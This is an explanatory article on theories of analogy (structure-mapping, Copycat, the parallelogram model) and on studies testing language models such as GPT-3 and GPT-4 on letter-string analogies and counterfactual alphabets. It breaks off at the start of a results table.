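# How AI models are tested on analogy, abstraction and creative problem solving

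## What do analogy, abstraction, insight and creative thinking mean here?

Psychologists have devised many tests of whether people can see a pattern that two unlike things share, work out a rule from a few examples, drop a misleading view of a problem, or come up with new ideas. Most of the classic tests date from the twentieth century and were designed to compare people with one another. Researchers now also give these tests to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mainly large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have built further tests for machines alone. They have long disagreed about what the results mean. Some take a model's correct answers as a sign of a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems, while others suspect that the answers come from similar text in the model's training data. It is also unclear, and disputed, how much a score on a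 short test reveals about creative work.

### Analogy and abstraction

An analogy is a mapping between two situations that pairs their parts so that the relations among the parts match. For example, if abc becomes abd, what does ijk become? The usual answer is ijl. The solver pairs a with i, b with j and c with k, notices that the last letter of abc changed to the next letter of the alphabet, and changes k in the same way. The familiar situation, here abc and its change, is the source of the analogy, and the new one, ijk, is the target. They share a relational structure, which is the pattern of relations among the parts, whatever the parts are. Here the structure is three consecutive letters, the last of which moves up by one.

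Another possible answer is ijd, which follows if the solver describes the change as "replace the last letter with d". The puzzle allows this, but it seems a poorer answer because it carries over a particular letter and loses the relation. Structure-mapping theory, an influential account of analogy, is meant in part to explain why people prefer to carry over relations.

The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1923), in *The Nature of "Intelligence"*, split this kind of thinking into two steps. In the first, the eduction (drawing out) of relations, a person who has two things in mind tends to become aware of a relation between them. In the second, the eduction of correlates, a person who has one thing and a relation in mind tends to become aware of whatever stands in that relation to it. "White is to black as good is to ..." needs both steps. A person first sees that white and black are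 opposites, then applies that relation to good and gets bad. Spearman thought that perception had the same form. For example, a listener might hear two notes on a piano, then a third, and be asked for the note that stands to the third as the second stood to the first. He reported that musical people do this very easily and unmusical people hardly at all. He also pointed out that relations can themselves be related, as when a listener judges whether two musical intervals are the same, and he saw no limit to how many such levels a mind could form.

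In an entrance examination for adults, Spearman asked people to complete "warmth is to stove as sharpness is to ..." with "fireplace", "tool", "heat" or "cut". The answer is "tool", because warmth is an attribute of a stove and sharpness is an attribute of a tool. Some people of lower ability chose "cut", which is often associated with sharpness but is not something that has sharpness as an attribute. A system that had learned only which words often occur together could easily make the same mistake.

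Abstraction means forming a rule or concept that leaves out particulars and so applies to new cases. If "tab" becomes "bat", the rule might be to reverse the letters or to swap the first and last. A second example, "pots" becoming "stop", rules out the swap, which would have given "sotp". Both examples still fit a looser rule, to rearrange the letters into another English word, but a third example, "house" becoming "esuoh", rules that out too. The solver can then apply the reversal to any word. Any small set of examples fits many rules, so the solver also needs some sense of which rules are natural, and a test of abstraction partly measures whether that sense agrees with the test maker's.

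Transfer means using what was learned on one problem to solve another that looks different. A person who has worked out the reversal rule for words might try it on a row of coloured squares. This requires abstraction, because the rule must no longer depend on letters, and analogy, because the squares must take the place of the letters.

### Insight

An insight problem can't be solved the way people naturally first read it, so they have to see it differently. The best-known example comes from the German psychologist Karl Duncker, whose 1935 book on productive thinking appeared in English in 1945 as *On Problem Solving*. Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box full of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it, using a little melted wax to hold it in place. *Expectation Violation in Political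 Decision Making* reports that people found the problem extremely difficult, which Duncker explained by saying that they fixated on the objects' usual functions. Because the box was holding tacks, they saw it as a container and never considered using it as a shelf. Psychologists call this functional fixedness. People do better when they receive the box empty, with the tacks beside it. Since the materials and the solution are the same in both versions, a lack of knowledge about boxes can hardly explain why the first is harder.

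Such a problem becomes solvable through restructuring, a change in how the solver represents it. The idea comes from the Gestalt psychologists, an early twentieth-century school who held that the mind organises what it perceives into wholes. Vitello and Salvi (2023), in *Gestalt's Perspective on Insight*, describe the older view the school opposed, that people learn by trial and error which actions work and meet a problem by reproducing a solution that succeeded before. The Gestalt psychologists called this reproductive thinking and contrasted it with productive thinking, in which the solver breaks with old associations. They modelled this change on pictures such as the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations although its lines do not move. Wolfgang Köhler, a member of the school, watched a chimpanzee that could not reach some bananas begin to treat the crates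 in its cage as building blocks, stack them and climb up. He concluded that the animal had reorganised what it saw. Theories of how restructuring happens still differ.

Suddenness is the other mark of insight. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman*, a paper on insight in problem solving and navigation, contrasts gradual trial-and-error learning with insight, in which the whole solution appears at once. In a study by Janet Metcalfe that Vitello and Salvi describe, people rated how "warm", or close to a solution, they felt. On insight problems the ratings did not climb until the last ten seconds or so, while on problems that can be solved by step-by-step analysis they rose more steadily. People can have an "Aha!" experience over a wrong answer, however. A machine may not have such an experience at all, so it helps in comparisons with machines that insight problems are defined by the change of view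 they demand.

### Convergent and divergent thinking, and creativity

Convergent thinking is finding the single answer that fits all the constraints. One common test gives three words and asks for a fourth that pairs with each of them. For "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", the answer is "cheese". "Chocolate" fits "Swiss" and "cake" but not "cottage". Divergent thinking is producing many different answers to an open question. The standard example is listing uses for a brick, such as a doorstop, a bookend, a hammer or a weight for a tarpaulin.

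The distinction comes from J. P. Guilford, an American psychologist whose 1950 address to the American Psychological Association did much to start the modern study of creativity. He spoke of convergent and divergent "production". Guilford and Hoepfner (1966), in *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966*, define both as generating new information from given information. Divergent production emphasises variety and quantity, while convergent production emphasises reaching a unique answer, or the one conventionally accepted as best, and the given information probably determines the response in full. These were two of five mental operations in a scheme that also sorted abilities by four kinds of material (figures, symbols, meanings and behaviour) and six kinds of product, such as relations or transformations. That makes 120 possible abilities, and their 1966 catalogue describes tests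 for those that Guilford's group regarded as established.

This catalogue includes several of the ideas above. Verbal analogies and letter series, in which people find a rule and continue the sequence, fall mostly under "cognition", Guilford's word for discovery and understanding. A test in which people discover the rule that links two pairs of words and then complete a third pair falls under convergent production. So does a test in which people choose which of five objects, or parts of objects, could serve a stated purpose. Guilford and Hoepfner describe this ability as tearing objects out of their usual context, which is very close to what people must do to solve the candle problem. A problem can therefore require restructuring and still have one accepted answer. The brick question also requires people to think beyond an object's usual function, but it has no single answer.

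Guilford and Hoepfner scored the brick question for fluency, the flow of ideas, and for flexibility, the number of times a person moved from one class of use to another. Someone who wrote "a house, a wall, a chimney, a barn" would do respectably on fluency and badly on flexibility. Later researchers also score originality and elaboration. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, which compares people and AI on creative tasks, lists these four as the well-supported traits among the fifteen that Guilford ascribed to creative people.

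Researchers do not always use these labels consistently. *Development and validation of the creative personality and thinking styles scale* classifies the Remote Associates Test, the original three-word test, as a test of divergent thinking, perhaps because a solver may have to consider many associations before finding the word. But each item has one correct answer, so the task is convergent by Guilford's definition. The same paper cautions that such tests capture only one aspect of creative potential.

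By the standard definition, which is fairly settled, an idea or product is creative if it is both original and useful (many authors say "effective" or "appropriate" instead of "useful"). Using a brick to build a wall is useful but unoriginal, eating it is original but useless, and grinding it into pigment for paint is arguably both original and useful. The usual statement of the definition comes from a 2012 article by Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, and scholars often trace the idea to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, by Kim and Runco, reports that the 2012 article is still the most cited in the *Creativity Research Journal*, and that the definition has been hard to turn into a scoring rule. A simple average of ratings for originality and usefulness would give half marks to a wildly original but useless idea, which presumably should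 not earn them.

Researchers also agree less on the standard definition of creativity than the word "standard" suggests. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton calls the two-part version by far the most common but complains that the field has given too little attention to what "creativity" means. He proposes three criteria, based on the patent office's requirement that an invention be new, useful and non-obvious. *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* finds considerable disagreement even over what is being studied, perhaps because the literature ranges from psychology to philosophy and AI. The two criteria also apply to a product regardless of how it was made, so a poem or a design by a computer program could meet them. In 2023 Mark A. Runco published an article on updating the definition to account for what he calls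 the "artificial creativity" of AI.

### How researchers test a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training the network to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. To write an answer, the model computes how probable each possible next word or fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, typically by rewarding it when the final answer is correct.

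To test a model, a researcher gives it a prompt, a text containing the instructions, the problem and sometimes a solved example, and then scores its answer. The researcher can check an answer to the letter puzzle against a key, but needs human judges or a formula to score a list of uses for a brick. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so a careful researcher gives the model each problem several times. For comparison, a group of people, often students or paid volunteers recruited online, works on the same problems. The quality of the comparison depends on who these people are and the conditions they work under. Volunteers hurrying through a survey for a small fee may score well below what they could with more time and motivation.

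Some studies examine reasoning as well as answers. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,346 records of people thinking aloud on 30 problems, gave the same problems to models, and compared the people's spoken reasoning with the models' written reasoning. They did this because training and evaluation usually reward the outcome without examining the process, and a correct outcome alone doesn't show whether a model reasoned or relied on memorisation.

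### Validity and contamination

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. When a person does well on a set of analogies, psychologists infer a wider ability, and evidence about people supports that inference. Spearman could treat "cut" as a sign of weaker ability because he had measured the same people independently. More generally, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A machine's skills may not go together in the same way. A pocket calculator beats almost everyone at arithmetic, but that doesn't suggest it would do well at school. Although a language model is far more versatile than a calculator, a high score on word analogies still shows only that it can complete word analogies. Researchers have to check directly whether it would also notice a helpful parallel between two legal cases.

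Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Textbooks, encyclopedias and many web pages describe the candle problem together with its solution, so a model trained on them could repeat the solution without any restructuring. People sometimes know the problem too, but an experimenter can ask them and exclude those who do. Asking a model doesn't reliably reveal what its training data contained, and developers seldom publish that data in full. Close copies are also a problem because a riddle with new names and a new setting still has the same answer.

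Spearman described a version of this difficulty in 1923. Someone who gives "bad" as the opposite of "good" may have worked it out from the meaning of the words or simply recalled a familiar pair, and he thought that the two processes often occur together. He contrasted this with the sentence "The ... is the largest flying animal". Completing it takes a remembered fact as well as the meanings of the words, because the right answer would have been different in the age of the pterodactyls.

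Researchers try to get around contamination by writing new items and keeping them private, or by using counterfactual tasks, which change a convention in a familiar task so that memorised answers do not help. The letter puzzle, for example, might use a permuted alphabet, whose letters are in a new order that the problem states. If l and m swap places, k is now followed by m, and the answer for ijk becomes ijm. A model that has only memorised the ordinary puzzle will still answer ijl. Failure on such a task is harder to interpret than success, because keeping track of a strange alphabet is extra work for people as well as machines. New items do not settle the question of validity either, since a model may answer them correctly by exploiting a pattern in how the test makers write questions.

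## How is an analogy made, according to the main theories?

Physicists once explained the hydrogen atom by comparing it to the solar system, with the electron going round the nucleus as a planet goes round the sun. People who hear this don't conclude that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. A theory of analogy has to explain how they know what to carry over from the source and what to leave behind. There are three main accounts. In structure-mapping theory, people line up two descriptions and keep the relations that are connected to one another. In the account behind Copycat, a computer program that solves letter puzzles, people work out the descriptions and the match at the same time. In the parallelogram account, concepts are points in a space, and an analogy takes the step from one point to another and repeats it from a new starting point.

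### Structure-mapping theory

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that the quality of an analogy depends on the relations two things share, not on how much they have in common overall. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter whether they have the same shape, size or colour. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

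Gentner's solution was to sort knowledge into four kinds. Objects are things such as the sun and a planet. An attribute describes one object, for example that the sun is yellow. A relation links two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve".

To understand the atom, a person pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron, drops their attributes and tries to carry the relations across. The mapping has to be one-to-one, so the sun can't stand for both the nucleus and the electron. If two relations match, the things they relate must also match in the same roles, a rule later writers call parallel connectivity. Someone who matches "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus" can't also pair the planet with the nucleus.

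These rules still let in too much. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter, and the two relations have the same form, but people carry over only the first. Gentner explains this by the systematicity principle, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass, distance, attraction and revolving depend on one another. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. The dependence is clearest in the equations for the force between the two bodies:

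F = G × m(sun) × m(planet) / R² = m(sun) × a(sun) = m(planet) × a(planet)

G is the gravitational constant, m is mass, R is the distance between the bodies and a is acceleration. The force on each body is the same size, so the lighter one accelerates more. An equation of the same form holds for the atom, with electric charges in place of masses in the first expression for the force. Temperature appears in neither equation, so the analogy doesn't carry over "hotter than". Gentner assumes only that listeners recognise, perhaps vaguely, that force, mass and motion go together, not that they know the equations.

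Gentner designed the rules to ignore what the statements are about, because if people accepted only mappings that already seemed sensible, an analogy could never tell them anything new. An analogy can therefore suggest something false, and checking it is a separate step. For example, comparing the atom to the solar system suggests that electrons travel in planet-like orbits, an idea physicists later gave up.

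The theory also distinguishes analogy from other kinds of comparison. If someone says that a distant star system is like ours, both attributes and relations carry over, which Gentner calls literal similarity. "A sunflower looks like the sun" carries over only attributes and explains very little. In "the atom is a central force system", the source contains no particular objects, so the comparison is an abstraction.

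In Gentner's early studies, people wrote down what they took comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" to mean, and judges classified each assertion as an attribute or a relation. Relations outnumbered attributes in these interpretations, but not when the same people described objects. People also rated as most apt the analogies for which they had written the most relational information. These results are stronger evidence that people prefer relations than that they use any particular procedure to find them. In her encyclopedia entry *Analogy*, Gentner (2025) reports general agreement that people align like relations and pair objects by their roles. She is describing the reception of her own theory, but she also lists rival computer models and finds that the field has converged on many of the same properties.

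### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989), in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, turned the theory into a program that takes two descriptions written as logical statements. In their example, the description of the solar system includes the facts that the sun is hotter than the planet, attracts it and has more mass, and that the attraction and the difference in mass together cause the planet to revolve. The description of the atom includes the facts that the nucleus attracts the electron and has more mass, and that the electron revolves, but it doesn't include the cause of the revolution.

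The program first pairs statements that use the same relation. "The nucleus has a greater mass than the electron" pairs with both the sun's greater mass and its greater temperature, because all three statements use "greater than". The program then pairs the objects that hold the same positions in each pair of statements. Next, it combines these local matches into the largest sets it can build without breaking the one-to-one rule or parallel connectivity. Each set is a candidate mapping. If the source has a statement that connects to a mapping but is missing from the target, the program copies it to the target as a candidate inference. Here it infers that the mass difference and the attraction together cause the electron to revolve.

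The last step is scoring. A match scores 0.5 if the two statements use the same relation, and every match passes 80 per cent of its score down to the matches between its parts. Matches beneath a large connected structure therefore score higher. Falkenhainer and colleagues show this with water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial, and heat flowing along a bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The match between the beaker and the coffee scored 0.93 because they play matching roles in several statements, while the match between the pipe and the bar, which do so in only one, scored 0.63. The score of a whole mapping is the sum of the scores of its matches.

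For the atom, the program produced three mappings:

| Mapping | Score |
|---|---|
| Sun with nucleus, planet with electron, mass difference with mass difference | 6.03 |
| The same objects, but the sun's higher temperature with the nucleus's greater mass | 4.04 |
| The sun's mass with the electron's, the planet's mass with the nucleus's | 1.87 |

The temperature mapping scores lower mainly because nothing else in the description of the solar system depends on temperature, so mapping it does not carry over a connected system of relations.

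### Copycat

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a different approach in *The Copycat Project* (1984), a memo for MIT's AI laboratory. He and Melanie Mitchell then built the program, Copycat, which works on letter puzzles such as: if abc becomes abd, what should ijk become? The expected answer is ijl. Mitchell's *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (2001) presents these puzzles as small models of a general ability she calls conceptual slippage, which means letting one concept stand in for a related one when the situation calls for it.

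The puzzle "abc becomes abd, so xyz becomes what?" looks the same as the one with ijk until the solver reaches z, which has no next letter. People respond in several ways:

| Answer | What the solver does |
|---|---|
| xya | Goes round to the start of the alphabet |
| xyd | Replaces the last letter with d |
| xyy | Uses the letter before z, since there is none after it |
| xy | Replaces z with nothing |
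| wyz | Treats xyz as the mirror image of abc |

If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to? Most people say xya. Mitchell and Hofstadter ruled this out by giving Copycat an alphabet that stops at z, because they wanted to study how people deal with an impasse. Many people find the answer wyz insightful, even if they didn't think of it themselves. The string abc is at the start of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so a corresponds to z, and c to x. "Rightmost" then slips to "leftmost", and "next letter" to "previous letter". The rule "replace the rightmost letter with the next one" becomes "replace the leftmost letter with the previous one", which changes x to w.

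Hofstadter and Mitchell stress that nobody has a reason to describe z as "the last letter of the alphabet" until they try to match xyz with abc and get stuck, so the comparison changes the description. A program that settles its descriptions before mapping them would have to include every fact that might turn out to matter.

Copycat starts with the bare letters and three mechanisms:

- The concept network, or "Slipnet", contains concepts such as "successor", "rightmost" and "opposite", with links between related ones. A concept becomes more active when the program finds an instance of it, and some of the activity spreads to its neighbours. Each link has a resistance to slippage. When "opposite" is active, "first" can more easily slip to "last", and "successor" to "predecessor".
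- Small competing processes, or "codelets", each do one minor job, such as proposing that b follows a, that two letters form a group, or that c corresponds to z. Other codelets test the proposals, build the stronger ones and sometimes destroy what is already there.
- The "temperature" starts at 100 and falls as the codelets build a more coherent structure. As Mitchell and Hofstadter, in *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, explain, it both measures how well organised the structure is and controls how randomly the program makes its choices. At high temperatures almost anything can happen, and at low ones the program mostly follows the structure it has.

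Mitchell traces a run on a harder puzzle, in which abc becomes abd and the target is mrrjjj. Early on, a codelet records that the group rr has length two, but nothing connects to this fact and the concept of length becomes inactive. Later, because the program has grouped the other letters, it treats the single m as a group of one. Length becomes active again, and codelets find that the group lengths form the series one, two, three, which matches a, b, c. By now the temperature has dropped to 11, and the program lengthens the last group by one letter to get mrrjjjj.

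Copycat gives different answers on different runs because so many of its choices are random. In 1,000 runs it answered mrrkkk 705 times and mrrjjjj only 42 times. But the average final temperature was 43 for mrrkkk and 21 for mrrjjjj, and a lower temperature indicates a better answer by the program's own measure. Many people would probably also judge mrrjjjj to be the better answer.

### Who writes the descriptions?

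Hofstadter and his collaborators have objected that the Structure-Mapping Engine skips the hard part of making an analogy, because people write its descriptions by hand. In the atom example, someone had already chosen which facts to include and had used the same word, "attracts", for gravity and for the pull between electric charges. Recognizing that these two forces are the same kind of thing is arguably most of what making the analogy involves.

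An experiment by Falkenhainer and colleagues shows how much the shared labels contribute. In the comparison of water and heat, they let the program match any statement with any other, whatever its relation or type. It found 74 possible pairings instead of 14 and combined them into 26 mappings instead of three. Four mappings tied for the highest score. Two paired temperature with pressure, the sensible reading, and two paired it with the diameter of the containers. The preference for connected structure was not enough to decide between them.

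Falkenhainer and colleagues warned that a program tailored to each example would amount to a series of "wind-up toys". They therefore kept the matching rules fixed, reused one vocabulary across examples and tried descriptions that other programs had generated. In the comparison of water and heat, descriptions from one such program led to fewer spurious mappings than many of the handwritten ones.

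A later program called CogSketch turns drawings into descriptions and passes them to the Structure-Mapping Engine. Together they answered 44 of 48 problems from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern of shapes. The four they missed were among the six that people find hardest. *Incremental Structure-mapping* (Forbus, Ferguson and Gentner, 1994) gave the engine a way to extend a mapping as new information arrives, so the description needn't be complete at the start. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) defend the approach more generally, arguing that properties such as one-to-one mapping and systematicity hold for many kinds of comparison, from visual perception to changes in people's concepts. If so, it makes sense to study the mapping step by itself.

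I don't think these replies fully answer the objection based on the xyz puzzle, since adding to a mapping is different from giving up a description because the mapping has failed. But Copycat depends on handmade knowledge too. Its designers chose the concepts in its network, and its rules assume that exactly one letter changes. Mitchell acknowledges that nobody had yet shown such a system would work in realistic situations, which need far more concepts.

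A recent ranking favours the structure-mapping programs, partly because of how it assigns points. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) scored systems from 0 to 1 on how closely they resemble human thinking. Half of the score depends on whether a system has the mechanisms that psychological theories propose, a quarter on the breadth of its abilities and a quarter on how well its performance matches people's. CogSketch scored 0.565, the Structure-Mapping Engine 0.549, a logic-based metaphor program called METCL 0.413, and large language models 0.324.

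Four of the six mechanisms on the list come from structure-mapping theory, so a program written to implement that theory was bound to do well. The performance score for the two leading programs rests on a single test. The language models were mostly released between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, so they are old by now. Donvito and Lieto also tried giving the three parts equal weight and making sensory and motor skills count for less. The language models then overtook METCL, by 0.496 to 0.440, but stayed behind the other two. The ranking did not include Copycat. The language models scored low mainly because nobody built these mechanisms into them. Finding out whether training produces something similar would require studying their internal workings.

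### The parallelogram

The third account applies to analogies made of four words, A is to B as C is to D. In 1973 David Rumelhart and A. A. Abrahamson proposed that concepts are points in a mental space where similar things lie close together. The relation between A and B is the step from A to B. The solver takes the same step from C and chooses the word nearest to the resulting point, C + B − A, as D. The four points then form a parallelogram.

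Gentner's encyclopedia entry uses the example "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ...", to which people tended to answer "fox". To see how this works, suppose that two invented scores out of ten describe each animal, the first for size and the second for fierceness. Horse is (8, 2), donkey is (6, 2) and wolf is (5, 8). The predicted answer lies at

(5, 8) + (6, 2) − (8, 2) = (3, 8).

If fox is at (3, 7), cat at (2, 4), dog at (5, 4) and lion at (8, 9), then fox is nearest, at one unit away, and cat is next, at about 4.1 units.

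Modern word vectors made the idea popular again. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a list of numbers, often 300, based on the words that occur around it in large amounts of text. In a famous demonstration, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a result close to the vector for "queen". The method is less reliable than this example suggests, because the nearest word is often one of the three in the question, and researchers get the expected answer only by excluding those.

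Gentner had already criticised spatial models in 1983, arguing that they represent attributes well but capture very little about relations between objects, especially higher-order ones. The step from horse to donkey can mean "somewhat smaller", but a spatial model has no obvious way to represent one thing causing another. The account therefore explains short word analogies, but it would need substantial additions to handle the analogy between the solar system and the atom.

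In 2020 Joshua Peterson, Dawn Chen and Thomas Griffiths raised a different objection. In the example above, fox is also the animal closest to wolf, so a person who ignored the horse and the donkey would still give the right answer. They collected a large set of human completions and compared how well the parallelogram and simple rules of this sort predicted them. The parallelogram predicted people's most common answers fairly well, but over the full range of answers it did worse than a rule based only on similarity to C.

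*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), which Griffiths also co-wrote, suggests that the earlier result may reflect how people come up with answers more than a flaw in the theory. Thinking of a good fourth word is hard, and people may settle for whatever comes to mind even though they would recognise a better answer. To test this, the researchers gave the same 846 items to six language models: two small reasoning models from OpenAI, and four open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and Google. Each model answered each item 40 times, giving 203,040 responses to compare with 26,265 from people in the earlier study. The researchers then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 of the completed analogies, from 1 to 7, on how similar the second relation was to the first.

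Raters slightly preferred the models' answers. Five of the six models scored between 0.08 and 0.18 of a point higher than people, and the sixth did no better than people. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ...", the models' "shock" scored 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62. The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better. When the researchers used GloVe vectors to rank about 2.2 million words for each item, 86 per cent of the models' answers fell within the top 0.1 per cent, against 78 per cent of people's.

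However, the rule that looks for words similar to C did better still, at 89 and 84 per cent. The stronger evidence for the parallelogram comes from ratings of the answers' quality. The more closely the models' answers to an item fitted the parallelogram, compared with people's answers, the more raters preferred them (a standardised regression coefficient of about 0.2). Being closer to C slightly reduced the preference. Raters also liked the models' answers more when those answers used less common words, but the effect of the parallelogram remained after the researchers allowed for this.

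The models' advantage came largely from consistency. Their most common answer to an item made up 85 per cent of their responses, compared with 64 per cent for people, who also gave many weaker answers. When the researchers compared only the most common answers, the advantage disappeared, and two of the models did worse than people. Some of the consistency came from the settings, which kept the open models from producing unlikely words.

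Liu and colleagues also adjusted the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms better, using other word pairs. The parallelogram's top prediction then matched a human answer 9.8 per cent of the time, up from 4.8 per cent. The correlation between its predictions and the human ratings rose from 0.16 to 0.24, still weak. I think the study is reasonable evidence that the parallelogram captures part of what makes a word analogy good. It is much weaker evidence about how people or models find the answer, and Liu and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Vectors taken from inside four of the models predicted the ratings less well than GloVe did.

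### What a test should vary

If structure-mapping theory is right, a test should vary surface resemblance separately from relational structure. Falkenhainer and colleagues used a story about a hawk who gives some feathers to a hunter, who then promises not to attack her. In one comparison story, a country wins peace by selling computers to its enemy. In another, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman, who later shoots her. The Structure-Mapping Engine scored the country story higher when it matched relations (22.4 to 16.8) and the eagle story higher when it matched only surface features (7.7 to 6.4). People judged stories with shared relations to be the sounder analogies, but stories with similar characters more readily reminded them of the original. A test can also give similar objects different roles. If a dog chases a cat in the source and a cat chases a mouse in the target, the first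 cat corresponds to the mouse, and people find such mappings harder.

Based on Copycat, one way to test analogy is to vary how much the solver has to redescribe the problem. The target ijk needs no slippage. With kji, most people let "rightmost" slip to "leftmost" and answer lji. The target xyz requires several slippages at once. Since these puzzles have more than one defensible answer, a test should record the range of answers over many attempts instead of accepting only one. Researchers who test language models on letter strings have mostly varied the alphabet rather than the amount of slippage.

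Under the parallelogram account, a test should include items where applying the relation gives a different answer from choosing the most similar word. With the invented scores above, reversing the first pair produces such an item. For "donkey is to horse as wolf is to ...", the predicted point is (7, 8), and the nearest animal is now the lion. A solver who only looks for an animal similar to a wolf will answer "fox" to both the original and the reversed item.

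## Can language models solve analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet?

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 several analogy tests, including letter puzzles like Copycat's. They reported that it matched or beat university students on most of the tests. The paper came out in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 and started an argument over whether GPT-3 had solved the puzzles by analogy or because they resembled its training data.

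### The claim about GPT-3

Webb and colleagues wanted to know whether the model could solve analogies "zero-shot", meaning with no training on the task. Each letter problem gave a source pair, such as abcd and abce, and a target, such as ijkl. One of six rules linked the source pair:

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | abcd becomes abcde |
| Successor (change the last letter to the next one) | abcd becomes abce |
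| Predecessor (change the first letter to the previous one) | bcde becomes acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcde becomes abcde |
| Fix the sequence | abcwe becomes abcde |
| Sort | adcbe becomes abcde |

In the simplest problems, the target was another stretch of the alphabet. Harder ones added one to three "generalizations" that made the target look less like the source. The target might use numbers, double every letter (iijjkkll), run backwards (lkji) or have an x after each letter (ixjxkxlx). GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles wrote out their answers. The odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times as high for GPT-3 as for the students. If the students had got 60 per cent right, that ratio would put GPT-3 at about 73 per cent. GPT-3's advantage came mainly from the simplest problems.

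The other large test, the Digit Matrices, was a new test that follows the rules of Raven's Progressive Matrices but uses digits instead of shapes, because GPT-3 could not process images. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4 and 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. In some problems several rules apply at once, and in others one column combines the digits of the other two. GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 students when it had to write the answer (an odds ratio of 1.88) and much better when it chose from a list (6.27). The students varied a lot, and the best made no mistakes.

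GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same problems. Their scores across problem types had a correlation of 0.70 for letter strings and 0.39 for digit matrices. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an "emergent" ability to reason by analogy, without being trained to do so. Their best argument was that they had written the Digit Matrices themselves, so the problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. They were more cautious about the letter strings, where GPT-3 did worse if they left out the opening line "Let's try to complete the pattern" or phrased the problem as a full sentence.

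### Changing the alphabet

Counterfactual tasks test whether a model has learned a general procedure or facts that hold only under the usual conditions. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a task as turning an input *x* into an output *f*(*x*) under conditions *w* that people usually leave unstated. For addition, one of those conditions is that numbers are in base ten, so 27 + 15 = 42. In base nine, the same sum is 43, because 7 and 5 make one nine and three units. The procedure of adding columns and carrying is the same in both bases. A model that has learned the procedure should therefore do about as well in either base, while a model that has learned facts about base ten should do worse in base nine.

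A drop in score supports the inference only if the model understood the new condition and the two versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues checked understanding with questions such as which number follows 8 in base nine. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, including chess with the knights and bishops swapped and guitar chords in an altered tuning. On most tasks the models beat chance under the new conditions but did consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have some abstract skill but also rely on procedures that work only in familiar conditions.

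Changing the order of the alphabet makes letter-string analogies unfamiliar. Suppose the order is m, q, a, t, z. If mqa becomes mqt, what does qat become? The last letter of mqa has changed from a to t, the next letter in this order. The letter after t is z, so qat becomes qaz.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled all 26 letters, so the alphabet began x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. They also widened the spacing between letters from one to two. In their version xylk becomes xylb, skipping w, and tnjr becomes tnja, skipping q. They gave 50 problems of each type to GPT-3 and one of each to 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington. The students did about as well as on the ordinary problems. GPT-3's accuracy fell below 10 per cent on four of the six rules and held up only on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting. As Hodel and West point out, a solver can answer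 those two using only letters already in the string.

Hodel and West also doubted that the original letter strings were new to GPT-3. Webb and colleagues had told their reviewers that the model might have been trained on web pages containing such puzzles, and ChatGPT gave examples when Hodel and West asked it for a "copycat problem". They acknowledged that this was only circumstantial evidence, because ChatGPT had trained on more data than GPT-3. They also offered another explanation for why people and GPT-3 did worse on the same problems. People write down fewer solutions to problems they find hard, so a model trained on their text would have less to learn from for those problems.

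Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger and more systematic version. Melanie Mitchell had earlier built Copycat with Hofstadter. They made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, seven for each number, and also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 263 people recruited online, who solved 14 problems each. The table gives the share of correct answers across all the alphabets, except that the results for two and three generalizations, and GPT-3's for one, leave out the symbols.

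| Generalizations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
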